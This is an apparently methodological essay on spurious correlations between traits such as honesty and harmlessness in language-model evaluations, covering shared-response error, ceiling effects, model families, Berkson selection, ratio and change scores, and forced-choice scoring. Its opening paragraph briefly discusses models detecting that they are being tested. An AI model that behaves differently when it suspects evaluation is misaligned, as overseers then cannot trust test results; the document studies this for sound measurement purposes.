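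No study seems to have measured how models' suspicion of being tested affects the correlations between traits. The published figures cover how often models suspect a test and how single scores change. Comparing correlations in transcripts with and without voiced suspicion would be a start, but the two groups would differ in other ways, because blatant scenarios raise more suspicion and may also be easier to pass. Running the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions would be better, but this is getting harder to do. OpenAI reports that even when it replays real conversations, inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that the setting is artificial.

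## Sampling of responses, test items and models

An evaluator samples responses from each model, items from all the questions that could test a trait, and models from all those that exist. Even with a fair judge and a neutral template, any of these samples can distort a correlation between traits, and enlarging one does not correct distortion from the other two.

### Two scores from the same responses

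Suppose a judge scores 25 responses from each model for honesty and harmlessness. Occasionally a model loses track of the conversation, and the judge rightly gives that response low scores on both traits. A model that by chance does this unusually often in its 25 responses gets a low average on both traits, even though its next 25 might have been fine.

Write each mark as the model's true average plus the amount by which this response departs from it. Let σ²(B) be the variance of the true averages between models and σ²(W) the variance of responses within a model, the same for both traits. Let r(B) be the correlation between the models' true averages, and r(W) the correlation between the two departures within a response. As in the halo example with 500 responses per model, averaging n responses divides only the within-model part by n, so the observed averages correlate at

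r = [σ²(B) · r(B) + σ²(W) · r(W)/n] / [σ²(B) + σ²(W)/n]

Suppose two unrelated traits each have a between-model variance of 0.04 and a response variance of 1, with a within-response correlation of 0.6. If both traits are scored on the same 25 responses per model, the expected correlation between models' average scores is 0.024 / 0.08 = 0.30. With 400 shared responses, it is 0.0015 / 0.0425 = 0.035. If the judge marks honesty on one set of responses and harmlessness on another, the within-response correlation no longer contributes, and the correlation between the averages is zero on average. A single study could still find a correlation far from zero, because chance correlations across 24 models have a standard deviation of about 0.21.

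| Responses per model | Unrelated traits, shared responses | Traits correlated at 0.6, shared responses | Traits correlated at 0.6, separate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.30 from 25 responses could come from unrelated traits scored on the same responses or from strongly related traits scored on different responses.

The within-response correlation may be real, since responses that go wrong often go wrong in several ways, but it describes responses, not models. If it is negative, shared responses will lower the correlation between models.

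Collecting more responses helps only if they are reasonably independent. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), n samples on one problem are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between samples on the same problem. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, and in the paper's example 256 samples per problem are equivalent to about two. If the 400 responses above were 16 samples on each of 25 prompts, with ρ at 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 47 independent responses, and the spurious correlation would be 0.21 instead of 0.035.

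For correlations across models, ρ should include only the effects of a prompt that are specific to each model. A prompt that lowers every model's score equally does not change the correlations. Published values of ρ usually include this shared difficulty, so they overstate the problem for correlations across models.

New prompts may not be independent either, if a generator wrote them from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results on prompts from the same template. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule correlated at 0.90 on average across 30 models, so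 the benchmark carried as much information as about 130 independent questions, roughly a fortieth of its nominal size.

The simplest remedy for shared-response error is to mark honesty on half of the prompts and harmlessness on the other half. This makes each score less precise, since it is based on half as many responses. A researcher who wants to keep all the marks can instead estimate the covariance between honesty and harmlessness marks within models, divide it by the number of responses per model, and subtract the result from the covariance of the models' average marks.

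### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test separates models poorly when most of them score near its maximum. The blog post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model that converts scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier of mathematics problems into a general capability index. The index can be estimated to within about 0.75 points for a model that scores 50%, but only to within about 4 points for one that scores 95%. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, and they call the same problem near the minimum score a floor effect.

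A ceiling on scores can weaken some correlations more than others, so that a single ability looks like two. It can't make unrelated traits correlate, because if models' honesty is statistically independent of their harmlessness, an honesty score compressed by the ceiling is too.

Suppose a test has four noise-free pass/fail items that depend on one ability. Only the best 10% of models pass the two hard items, while the best 90% pass the two easy ones. Items of equal difficulty correlate at 1, but a hard item and an easy item correlate at only 0.11, because most of the models that pass the easy one fail the hard one. A principal component analysis gives two components, with 56% and 44% of the variance. The second is a difficulty factor, which separates hard items from easy ones and does not reflect a second ability.

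Something similar may have affected Kearns's analysis of the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, the part that the tests share. A second accounted for 16% and had its largest weights on some of the harder puzzles, such as keeping track of objects that people swap. After Kearns applied a logit transformation, which stretches out differences near the lowest and highest possible scores, the first three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding model size to the analysis barely changed these shares, so the dominant factor split up because of the new scale.

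The same transformation can have the opposite effect. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 96 recent model configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting, on 12 benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance in the raw scores and 91.8% after a logit transformation of the benchmarks scored as percentages. The size of a general factor therefore depends partly on the scale used to report test results.

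Scoring each item as pass or fail makes the problem worse. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) summarised 22 benchmarks by their effective dimensionality, which is the number of equally strong, independent dimensions that would spread the variance to the same degree. The paper estimates that pass/fail data roughly double this number. The coding benchmark BigCodeBench had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight or nine of its components were larger than those in shuffled data.

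### Tests that need a second ability

Two tests may also correlate because both require an ability that neither is meant to measure. For example, a model that misreads long scenarios loses points on both honesty and harmlessness tests that use them. Differences in reading ability between models then raise the correlation in the same way as a model-by-template effect.

Reading ability is a real property of the models, but here it affects their scores without affecting their honesty or harmlessness, so the correlation is spurious. If better reading also made models more honest and less harmful in use, it would be a common cause of both traits. An evaluator could distinguish these cases by making the scenarios shorter and simpler. The correlation should then shrink if it comes from reading demands rather than from the traits.

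Ability tests for language models show how hard it is to separate such demands. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) sorts 12 tests into four kinds of ability. It classes two school history tests as reading tests because their questions come with long passages. Across 591 models, scores on these tests correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with scores on tests of specialised knowledge, and the two supposed abilities merged into one factor. The correlation may arise because models that read well also know more, but it is just as possible that the history questions require both reading and knowledge.

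The choice of items can make an ability look more unified. Ilić and Gignac dropped some items because scores on them did not correlate positively with scores on the rest of the test. This is normal practice and makes a test more consistent, but it may also remove the items that would have shown that an ability is uneven.

### Models from the same family

Developers release models in families, and many entries on public leaderboards are small modifications of the same base model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports a median correlation of between 0.68 and 0.78 between the results of two models from the same family, depending on the definition of a family.

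Near-duplicates do not push a correlation between traits in any particular direction, but they make large accidents more likely. Suppose an evaluator tests 24 models, four from each of six families, and models from the same family correlate at 0.7 on each trait. When the traits are unrelated, the design effect for their correlation uses the product of the two family correlations:

1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.47

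The 24 models are then equivalent to about ten independent ones. The standard deviation of a chance correlation rises from 0.21 to about 0.34, so a correlation of 0.5 between unrelated traits would no longer be unusual.

Removing near-duplicates changed the results little in the largest samples. Ilić and Gignac used increasingly strict rules to cut 3,862 models to 2,415, then 1,599, then 591. The three reduced samples gave very similar results. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that reducing 148 models to the best one from each of 96 families lowered the effective dimensionality only from 4.80 to 4.33.

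The first factor's share of the common variance was less stable in Zhu's smaller sample. It rose from 74.5% to 90.2% when Zhu kept one configuration of each base model, which cut the sample from 96 to 89. Zhu treats this as evidence that duplicates had not inflated the factor. But a change of about 16 percentage points after removing seven cases also suggests that the share is a fragile statistic.

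### Mixtures of groups

A sample that combines two kinds of model can show a correlation that exists within neither. Let a share p of the models belong to one group, let the groups differ by d standard deviations on both traits, and let the traits be unrelated inside each group. Over the whole sample they correlate at

r = p(1 − p)d² / [1 + p(1 − p)d²]

Two groups of equal size that differ by two standard deviations on each trait give a correlation of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If only three of 24 models belong to the second group, the correlation is still 0.30. If the second group is higher on one trait and lower on the other, the correlation becomes negative.

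Whether such a correlation is spurious depends on why the groups differ. If only one group had alignment training, that training may be a common cause that raised both honesty and harmlessness, and a sample of only trained models would not show its effect. But one developer's models may be more honest for one reason and more harmless for an unrelated one, which would make the correlation a coincidence. Testing more models from the same two developers cannot reveal this, because two groups provide only one comparison, and any two traits that differ between the groups will correlate across them, either positively or negatively.

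A family of models can be a group in this sense. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of benchmark scores. The second component combined good results on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, with weak results on vision and advanced mathematics. This mix turned out to be typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

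Mixtures can even reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The rank correlation was 0.50 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, since large models do better than small ones on both tests. Correlations between other pairs of tests vary much less. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, two broad benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subpopulations they examined.

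Because of the reversal, a ranking of those 188 models by average score would be a poor measure of either skill. When two standardised scores correlate at −0.64, their average correlates with each at only √[(1 − 0.64)/2] = 0.42, and Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weighting raises both correlations at once.

### Selecting the best models

Choosing models by their total score creates a negative correlation between the parts of the total. Suppose honesty and harmlessness are independent across all models, and an evaluator studies only those whose two scores add up to more than a threshold. A model with low honesty can pass only if its harmlessness is high, and vice versa, so the traits seem to trade off among the selected models. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946.

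The effect is strong. For normally distributed traits, the correlations are:

| Models in the sample | Traits unrelated in all models | Traits correlated at 0.5 in all models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best half by total | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Best tenth by total | −0.71 | −0.33 |

Evaluators often make this kind of selection unintentionally. Developers may not release a model that does badly overall, and researchers studying "frontier" models often pick them from the top of an index. Keeping only the best member of each family to remove near-duplicates is a milder case. Selection may also partly explain why MATH and MuSR correlated negatively in the curated subset, although Sha and Zhao do not give this as the reason.

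The negative correlation is real among the models above the threshold, so a company choosing among them would have to give up some honesty to get more harmlessness. But it is spurious as a claim about models in general, and it is not evidence that training for one trait damages the other.

### The general factor of capability

Researchers have studied correlations across models most thoroughly for ability. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single factor or principal component accounts for most of the differences in their scores. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests given to models. In people, the average correlation between cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

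*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger factor in 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the strongest factor in a small sample of well-known models, ranging from Llama 2 to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
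| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (74.5% of common variance) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because they mix shares of common variance with shares of total variance. Using fewer tests also raises the percentage. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance with five tests and 51% with 37.

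Not every study found one strong factor. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component captured only about half of the variance, and the second was borderline. Zhu notes that an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors in 29 models on 27 tasks. The number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the rule for when to stop extracting them.

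Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the dominant component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both cases. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

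### Adjusting for release date

A sample that spans several years mixes old, weak models with new, strong ones. Epoch AI notes in its benchmark correlation data that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when the models they cover have a wide range of release dates. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When a benchmark covers only one year of releases, its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

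A researcher can remove this trend by regressing each score on release date, then correlate the residuals, which show how much better or worse a model did than expected for its date. When Krakauer did this for 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71.

Zhu made the same adjustment in 96 configurations, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so its size is very uncertain. Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters instead of the date, and the average rank correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This is a clear reduction, but most of the correlation remained.

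Newer models are better at both mathematics and programming because developers have improved their data, training methods and hardware, so release date is not an artifact in the way that a shared judge is. These improvements are common causes of both abilities, and a sample of models released in the same month would largely hide their effect. The unadjusted correlation describes progress over the years, while the correlation adjusted for release date is more useful for choosing between current models or studying whether two abilities go together at a given stage of development. The same choice arises for honesty and harmlessness if developers have become better at training for both.

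Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to laboratories specialising in different techniques. With only seven models in each period, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

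### How large a first component arises by chance

Principal component analysis always produces a first component, even from random numbers. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, and each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of 37 scores add up to 37. If 37 traits were unrelated and the evaluator tested very many models, every eigenvalue would be close to 1, and each component would account for about 2.7% of the variance.

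With 24 models the picture is very different. There are 666 pairs of traits, and the correlation in each pair is off by about 0.21 from chance alone. The analysis searches for the weighted sum that makes the most of these accidents. In addition, 24 models can support at most 23 components, so the total of 37 has to fit into fewer of them. For n models and p unrelated traits, random matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue at approximately

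(1 + √(p/n))²

If 37 traits are independent and measured on 24 models, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix will be about (1 + √(37/24))² ≈ 5, or 14% of the variance, through sampling error alone. A first component of that size would therefore not be evidence of a general factor.

Simulations give more exact thresholds for small samples. The third column below shows the value that the largest eigenvalue exceeds in only 5% of random data sets. These values come from studies by Krakauer and Zhu and from *The Evaluation Blind Spot*.

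| Models | Tests | Largest eigenvalue by chance (95th percentile) | As a share of variance | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2.89 | 58% | 3.4 |
| 19 | 5 | 2.06 | 41% | 2.3 |
| 19 | 7 | 2.42 | 35% | 2.6 |
| 96 | 12 | 1.79 | 15% | 1.8 |

The formula gives slightly high values for very small samples and accurate values for larger ones. With seven models and five tests, a component could account for more than half the variance and still be noise.

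### Parallel analysis and resampling by family

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, applies this reasoning to each factor. The researcher generates many random data sets with the same number of models and tests as the real data, or makes them by shuffling each column of the real data separately, and records their eigenvalues. The researcher treats a factor as real only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues of the same rank in the random sets.

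The first eigenvalue, which reflects the general factor of capability, usually exceeds its threshold by a wide margin. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Krakauer's first eigenvalue was 4.50, against a threshold of 2.06. But in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, no eigenvalue exceeded its threshold for 19 leading models on the seven LiveBench scores. A narrow range of ability among these models could explain this, as could their selection from the top of the ranking. A sample of 19 can detect only a strong general factor, so a weaker one could still exist.

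Parallel analysis can also get the number of factors wrong, and Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that it does so in about a quarter of cases. In their own data it indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, and they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Zhu's test also kept one factor. Yet three factors predicted a benchmark left out of the analysis better than a single average did in linear models, while the average predicted better in models built from decision trees. With thousands of models in the sample, the eigenvalue threshold falls close to 1 and minor factors exceed it; Kearns's analysis kept five factors.

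A more serious weakness is that standard parallel analysis treats the models as independent. In the example above, the 24 models from six families had an effective sample size of about 9.7. Using that number in the formula instead of 24 raises the largest eigenvalue expected by chance for 37 traits from 5 to nearly 9, or 24% of the variance. Ordinary shuffling breaks up the families and so sets the threshold too low. When the families are of equal size, the researcher can shuffle whole families instead of individual models.

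Resampling by family shows how much a result depends on particular developers. The researcher draws families at random with replacement, includes every model from each family drawn, and recalculates the correlations many times. The spread of the results gives an uncertainty interval that accounts for similarity between related models. Leaving out one family at a time is simpler and shows which family affects the result most. Krakauer left out one model at a time, and the direction of the first component changed by 1.9 degrees on average. The largest change, 5.6 degrees, came from leaving out DeepSeek V3. This suggests that the result depends little on any single model, but it could still depend on a family, because a removed model's close relatives stay in the sample.

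Resampling works badly with few units. Each new sample repeats some models and omits others, which makes the data look simpler than they are. For the 19 models on LiveBench, the effective dimensionality was 4.74, but the 95% resampling interval of 3.10 to 4.60 did not contain that estimate. An interval based on six families would be at least as unreliable. A better safeguard is to repeat the study with models from developers not represented in the first sample.

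A factor that passes these checks is unlikely to be an accident of which models the researcher tested, but the checks do not identify its cause. Parallel analysis compares the data with simulated data in which no two scores are related. A shared judge, a demand for careful reading, steady progress over time and a single underlying trait would each produce stronger correlations than the simulated data contain, and could do so again in a new set of model families.

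## Ratios, shared baselines and forced choices

The last step of an evaluation uses a formula to turn marks into scores by adding, dividing, subtracting or ranking them. If the formulas for two traits share a quantity, the scores can correlate even when every mark is correct.

### Ratios with a common denominator

Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that two ratios can correlate just because they share a denominator, and called this spurious correlation. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* retells his illustration. A biologist divides the lengths of the femur and tibia in each skeleton by the length of the humerus, and expects a high correlation between the two ratios to confirm that the bones belong together. Unknown to the biologist, an imp has shuffled the bones between skeletons. The ratios still correlate, because a long humerus makes both of them small.

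Let V be a quantity's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean. If x, y and z are uncorrelated, Pearson's approximation is

r(x/z, y/z) ≈ V(z)² / √[(V(x)² + V(z)²) · (V(y)² + V(z)²)]

If the two numerators and their shared denominator, z, each vary by 10% of their mean, the correlation between the ratios is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. Half of the variation in each ratio comes from its numerator and half from z. If the numerators still vary by 10%, the correlation rises to 0.8 when z varies by 20% and falls to 0.2 when z varies by only 5%. Tu (2016) notes in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* that the approximation requires nonzero means and a denominator that varies little relative to its mean.

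Researchers often divide by size to remove its effect, but this works only if the numerator is proportional to the denominator. *Ratios* (2007) explains this with an example from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in which a researcher relates babies to storks across counties and divides both by the number of women. The invented data extrapolate to about ten babies in a county with no women. Babies per woman is therefore higher in small counties, and so is storks per woman, which makes the two ratios correlate. The same could happen if an evaluator counted dishonest and harmful statements per 1,000 words. If the counts grow more slowly than length, models that write short answers will look worse on both traits.

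### Rates that leave out refusals

Suppose eight models each receive the same 100 prompts, and a judge counts each model's dishonest answers and harmful answers. Four models answer every prompt. The other four refuse 50 prompts, all of which they would have answered well, so refusing does not reduce their number of bad answers. The evaluator divides each count by the number of prompts the model answered.

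| Dishonest and harmful answers | Rates for a model that answers 100 | Rates for a model that answers 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
| 10 and 20 | 10% and 20% | 20% and 40% |
| 20 and 10 | 20% and 10% | 40% and 20% |
| 20 and 20 | 20% and 20% | 40% and 40% |

The counts are uncorrelated across the eight models, but the rates correlate at 0.47. The cautious models have higher rates on both traits because they have a smaller denominator.

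Now suppose that the cautious models withhold good and bad answers in equal proportion. A model that would have given 10 dishonest answers to 100 prompts instead answers 50 prompts, five of them dishonestly, so its rate stays at 10%. The rates are then uncorrelated, but the raw counts correlate at 0.47. Whether to use rates or counts therefore depends on which prompts the models refuse. If every model answers every prompt, rates and counts give the same correlations, because dividing by a constant doesn't change them. Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for diet and exercise data in *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data*. Statistical models that use ratios are equivalent to ordinary linear models when the total is fixed, such as the 24 hours in a day, but can give very different results when it varies, as daily energy intake does.

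This arithmetical example applies to tests of refusal and over-refusal, where models differ greatly in how many prompts they answer. It does not show that any published evaluation is affected.

### Win rates against one baseline

Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard Auto score each model by how often it beats a single baseline model. Suppose a model's responses earn marks of 2 or 4 for honesty and for harmlessness, with all four combinations equally common. The baseline's response earns 3 on both traits for half of the prompts and 1 on both for the other half.

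| Model's marks for honesty and harmlessness | Against a baseline response marked 3 | Against a baseline response marked 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | loses both | wins both |
| 2 and 4 | loses, wins | wins both |
| 4 and 2 | wins, loses | wins both |
| 4 and 4 | wins both | wins both |

Across prompts, the model's scores on the two traits are uncorrelated, but its wins over the baseline correlate at 0.33, because the model tends to win on both traits when the baseline response is poor.

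Across models, however, free wins of this kind don't change the correlations. Every model gets the same free wins, so each win rate is 50% plus half the share of that model's responses that earn a 4. They would therefore not explain the high correlations between criteria that Feuer and colleagues found on Arena-Hard Auto.

A baseline can create a correlation between two traits across models if it favours some models on both. For example, a long response may look both more honest and more careful next to a very short baseline response, so models that write at length would gain on both traits. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that the choice of baseline changes rankings. They used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on 750 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs of models. With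 DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B and 0.82 when it was o3.

Much of that difference comes from lost information. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparing the others with o3 on those prompts does little to distinguish them. The study did not score separate traits, so it did not test whether a baseline ever favours the same models on two traits.

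### Change scores

A baseline that differs between models has a more direct effect. Suppose an evaluator gives four models a general safety test before fine-tuning and separate tests of honesty and harmlessness afterwards, then reports each trait's gain over the initial safety score.

| Model | Start | Honesty after | Harmlessness after | Honesty gain | Harmlessness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
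| First | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Third | 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Fourth | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The three measured scores are uncorrelated with one another, yet the two gains correlate at 0.5. Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, derive the general formula for independent x, y and z:

r(x − z, y − z) = σ²(z) / √[(σ²(x) + σ²(z)) · (σ²(y) + σ²(z))]

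In their simulations, a larger sample narrowed the uncertainty around the spurious correlation without reducing the correlation itself. A partial correlation, which holds z fixed, brought it back to about zero. That remedy is weaker when the researcher can only estimate z. In real measurements of gene activity, they found that subtracting one randomly chosen gene from all the others raised the average correlation between random pairs of genes from 0.02 to 0.59 in data that they had only log-transformed, and from 0.20 to 0.62 in data prepared with a standard correction method.

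Each gain in the table also correlates with the starting score, at −0.71. Fine-tuning therefore appears to help weak models most, even though the final scores are unrelated to the starting ones. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) argue that this problem has probably inflated results throughout the research on stroke recovery. Several studies had found that most stroke patients recover about 70% of the function they lose, and that initial scores predict 80% to 90% or more of the variance in recovery. Hope and colleagues could check individual patients' data in only one study. Among the 23 patients in that study who fitted the 70% rule, initial scores correlated at −0.95 with recovery but at only 0.75 with final scores.

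A limited scale makes this worse. Hope and colleagues simulated patients who all improved by 33 points on a 66-point scale, capping final scores at 66. Initial scores correlated at −0.90 with recovery, even though nobody's recovery was proportional to what they had lost. When they shuffled the final scores among the patients, the correlation was still −0.88. They conclude that such correlations cannot establish the 70% rule, but not that the rule is false.

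Percentage changes can even reverse a conclusion. In one of Tu's examples, surgeons treated 47 deep gum pockets, and the initial depth correlated at 0.354 with the percentage reduction. Compared with zero, this suggests that deeper pockets improved more. But if surgery reduces pockets of every depth by the same percentage on average, the expected correlation is

√[(1 − r(before, after)) / 2]

The depths before and after surgery correlated at 0.207, so the expected value is 0.63. The observed value, 0.354, is significantly lower, which means deeper pockets improved by a smaller percentage.

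A finding that alignment training helps the least honest models most would need the same check, especially if the best models already scored near the top of the scale. For language models, this warning rests only on arithmetic, because neither medical study examined AI evaluations.

### Scores that must add up to a constant

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents choose which of several statements describes them best instead of rating each one. *A Deep Learning-Based Latent Trait Model for Forced-Choice Personality Assessment* describes the traditional scoring, in which the chosen statement adds one point to its trait, the statement that fits least subtracts one from its trait, and the rest count zero. Every respondent's scores therefore add up to the same total. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. The same constraint arises if a judge divides 100 points among several criteria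 or assigns each response to exactly one category.

A constant total has a variance of zero. If k scores each have variance σ² and every pair correlates at r, then

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0, so r = −1/(k − 1)

Two constant-sum scores correlate at −1, five at −0.25 and 30 at −0.03. These figures do not depend on how the traits themselves correlate. If five traits all correlate at 0.9 and are otherwise alike, their scores still correlate at −0.25, because each score shows only how far a trait lies above or below the respondent's own average. A model that is excellent on all five gets the same profile as one that is poor on all five, so the method can't detect a general factor.

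*The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* (Merk, Schlotz and Falter, 2017) lists further defects of constant-sum scores that earlier psychometricians had identified. One is that the scores' covariances with any outside measure must add up to zero. If capability is positively related to some of the scores, it must therefore be negatively related to others, even when more capable models are better on every trait.

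### Why researchers still use forced choice

Forced choice removes several kinds of response bias. A respondent who must choose between two statements cannot agree with both or give everything a high number. If the statements are equally attractive, the respondent also cannot easily pick the more flattering one.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) compares ratings with forced choices in nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented characters with known levels of the Big Five traits. It responded to 60 statements twice, once by rating each statement and once by comparing them in 30 pairs matched to be about equally desirable. The researchers told the models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. With ratings, the instruction to impress produced a significant shift in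 the flattering direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

Scores from the pairs matched the characters' intended trait levels somewhat less well, though most correlations with the intended levels were still at least 0.5. This may be partly because there were 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues avoided constant-sum scoring, but they note that earlier forced-choice tests of language models often used simple scoring rules. Where those rules fix the total score, the negative correlations follow automatically, so a reported opposition between two traits is not evidence that they conflict.

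### What models of forced choice recover

Okada and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each statement has some appeal to the respondent, which depends on a trait and on chance, and that the respondent prefers the statement with more appeal. For one statement about trait T₁ and another about trait T₂, the preference for the first is

preference = constant + λ₁T₁ − λ₂T₂ + noise

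where each λ measures how strongly the statement reflects its trait. If both statements are forward-keyed, both λs are positive and the answer depends on the difference between the traits. If the second is reverse-keyed, λ₂ is negative and the answer depends on a weighted sum. Only pairs of the second kind say much about whether a respondent is high or low on both traits.

Those pairs are usually the easiest to fake, because one answer is plainly more flattering, as in a choice between "I keep my promises" and "I lose my temper easily". A test designer therefore has to trade resistance to faking against information about the overall level.

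In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) simulated forced-choice questionnaires with 5 to 30 traits. With mixed keying, the Thurstonian model recovered the correlations between traits accurately. When all statements were keyed in the same direction, the estimated correlations were clearly biased with five traits, but the bias fell to about 0.1 or less with ten or more. Respondents' average levels across all traits remained hard to recover. Even with 30 traits and unusually good items, the true and estimated averages correlated at no more than 0.85.

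Merk and colleagues were more optimistic about their own questionnaire, in which people rank seven statements at a time. After fitting a Thurstonian model to answers from 1,217 people, they judged its scores largely free of the constant-sum restrictions. But the statements within each block all point in the same direction, and that design performed poorly in the simulations. Okada and colleagues' results do not settle the question for language models, because a method can recover how the characters rank on each trait without recovering the correlations between traits.

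### Testing the formula itself

Publishing raw counts lets others try a different formula. For each trait, the evaluator can report how many prompts each model received, refused, answered well and answered badly. For change scores, the evaluator can also report the starting and final scores alongside the difference.

Using a separate baseline for each trait reduces the spurious correlation, but less so when the baselines correlate with each other. In the fine-tuning example, the evaluator could give two starting tests and subtract one test's score from the honesty score and the other's from the harmlessness score. If the two starting scores correlate at 0.8 and all the variances are equal, the spurious correlation falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. For win rates, the evaluator can use a different baseline model for each trait, preferably one of moderate strength, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues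 found that very strong and very weak models made the worst baselines.

The most general check is to simulate the formula on independent traits. The evaluator draws unrelated values for each trait, with averages and spreads like those in the real data, and applies the same divisions, subtractions or forced choices. Repeating this thousands of times shows which correlations the formula produces by itself. For two gains that share a starting score, with equal variances and 24 models, about 95% of the correlations would lie between 0.12 and 0.75, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would not be evidence that the traits are related. Pearson had already asked for something similar, writing that "a statement of the amount of spurious correlation ought always to be made".

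The simulation must keep any relationships that are not in question. Tu kept the correlation of 0.207 between depths before and after surgery, and 100,000 simulated samples gave an average of 0.64, close to the 0.63 from the formula. For rates that leave out refusals, the evaluator must also assume which answers the refusals replaced. The evaluator can see how much the result depends on that assumption by running the simulation twice, once with refusals replacing only good answers and once with refusals replacing good and bad answers alike.

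## Measuring several traits by several methods

A researcher can simulate a score formula because its steps are known, but has to check for a judge's unknown bias by measuring the same traits by another method and seeing which correlations remain. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting every correlation among the scores in one table.

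### Four kinds of entry

Each score in the matrix measures one trait by one method. Any two scores may share the trait, the method, both or neither, so there are four kinds of correlation.

| Entry | Example | Campbell and Fiske's name |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | One judge marks honesty twice | Reliability |
| Same trait, different methods | Two judges mark honesty | Validity |
| Different traits, same method | One judge marks honesty and harmlessness | Heterotrait-monomethod |
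| Different traits, different methods | One judge marks honesty, another marks harmlessness | Heterotrait-heteromethod |

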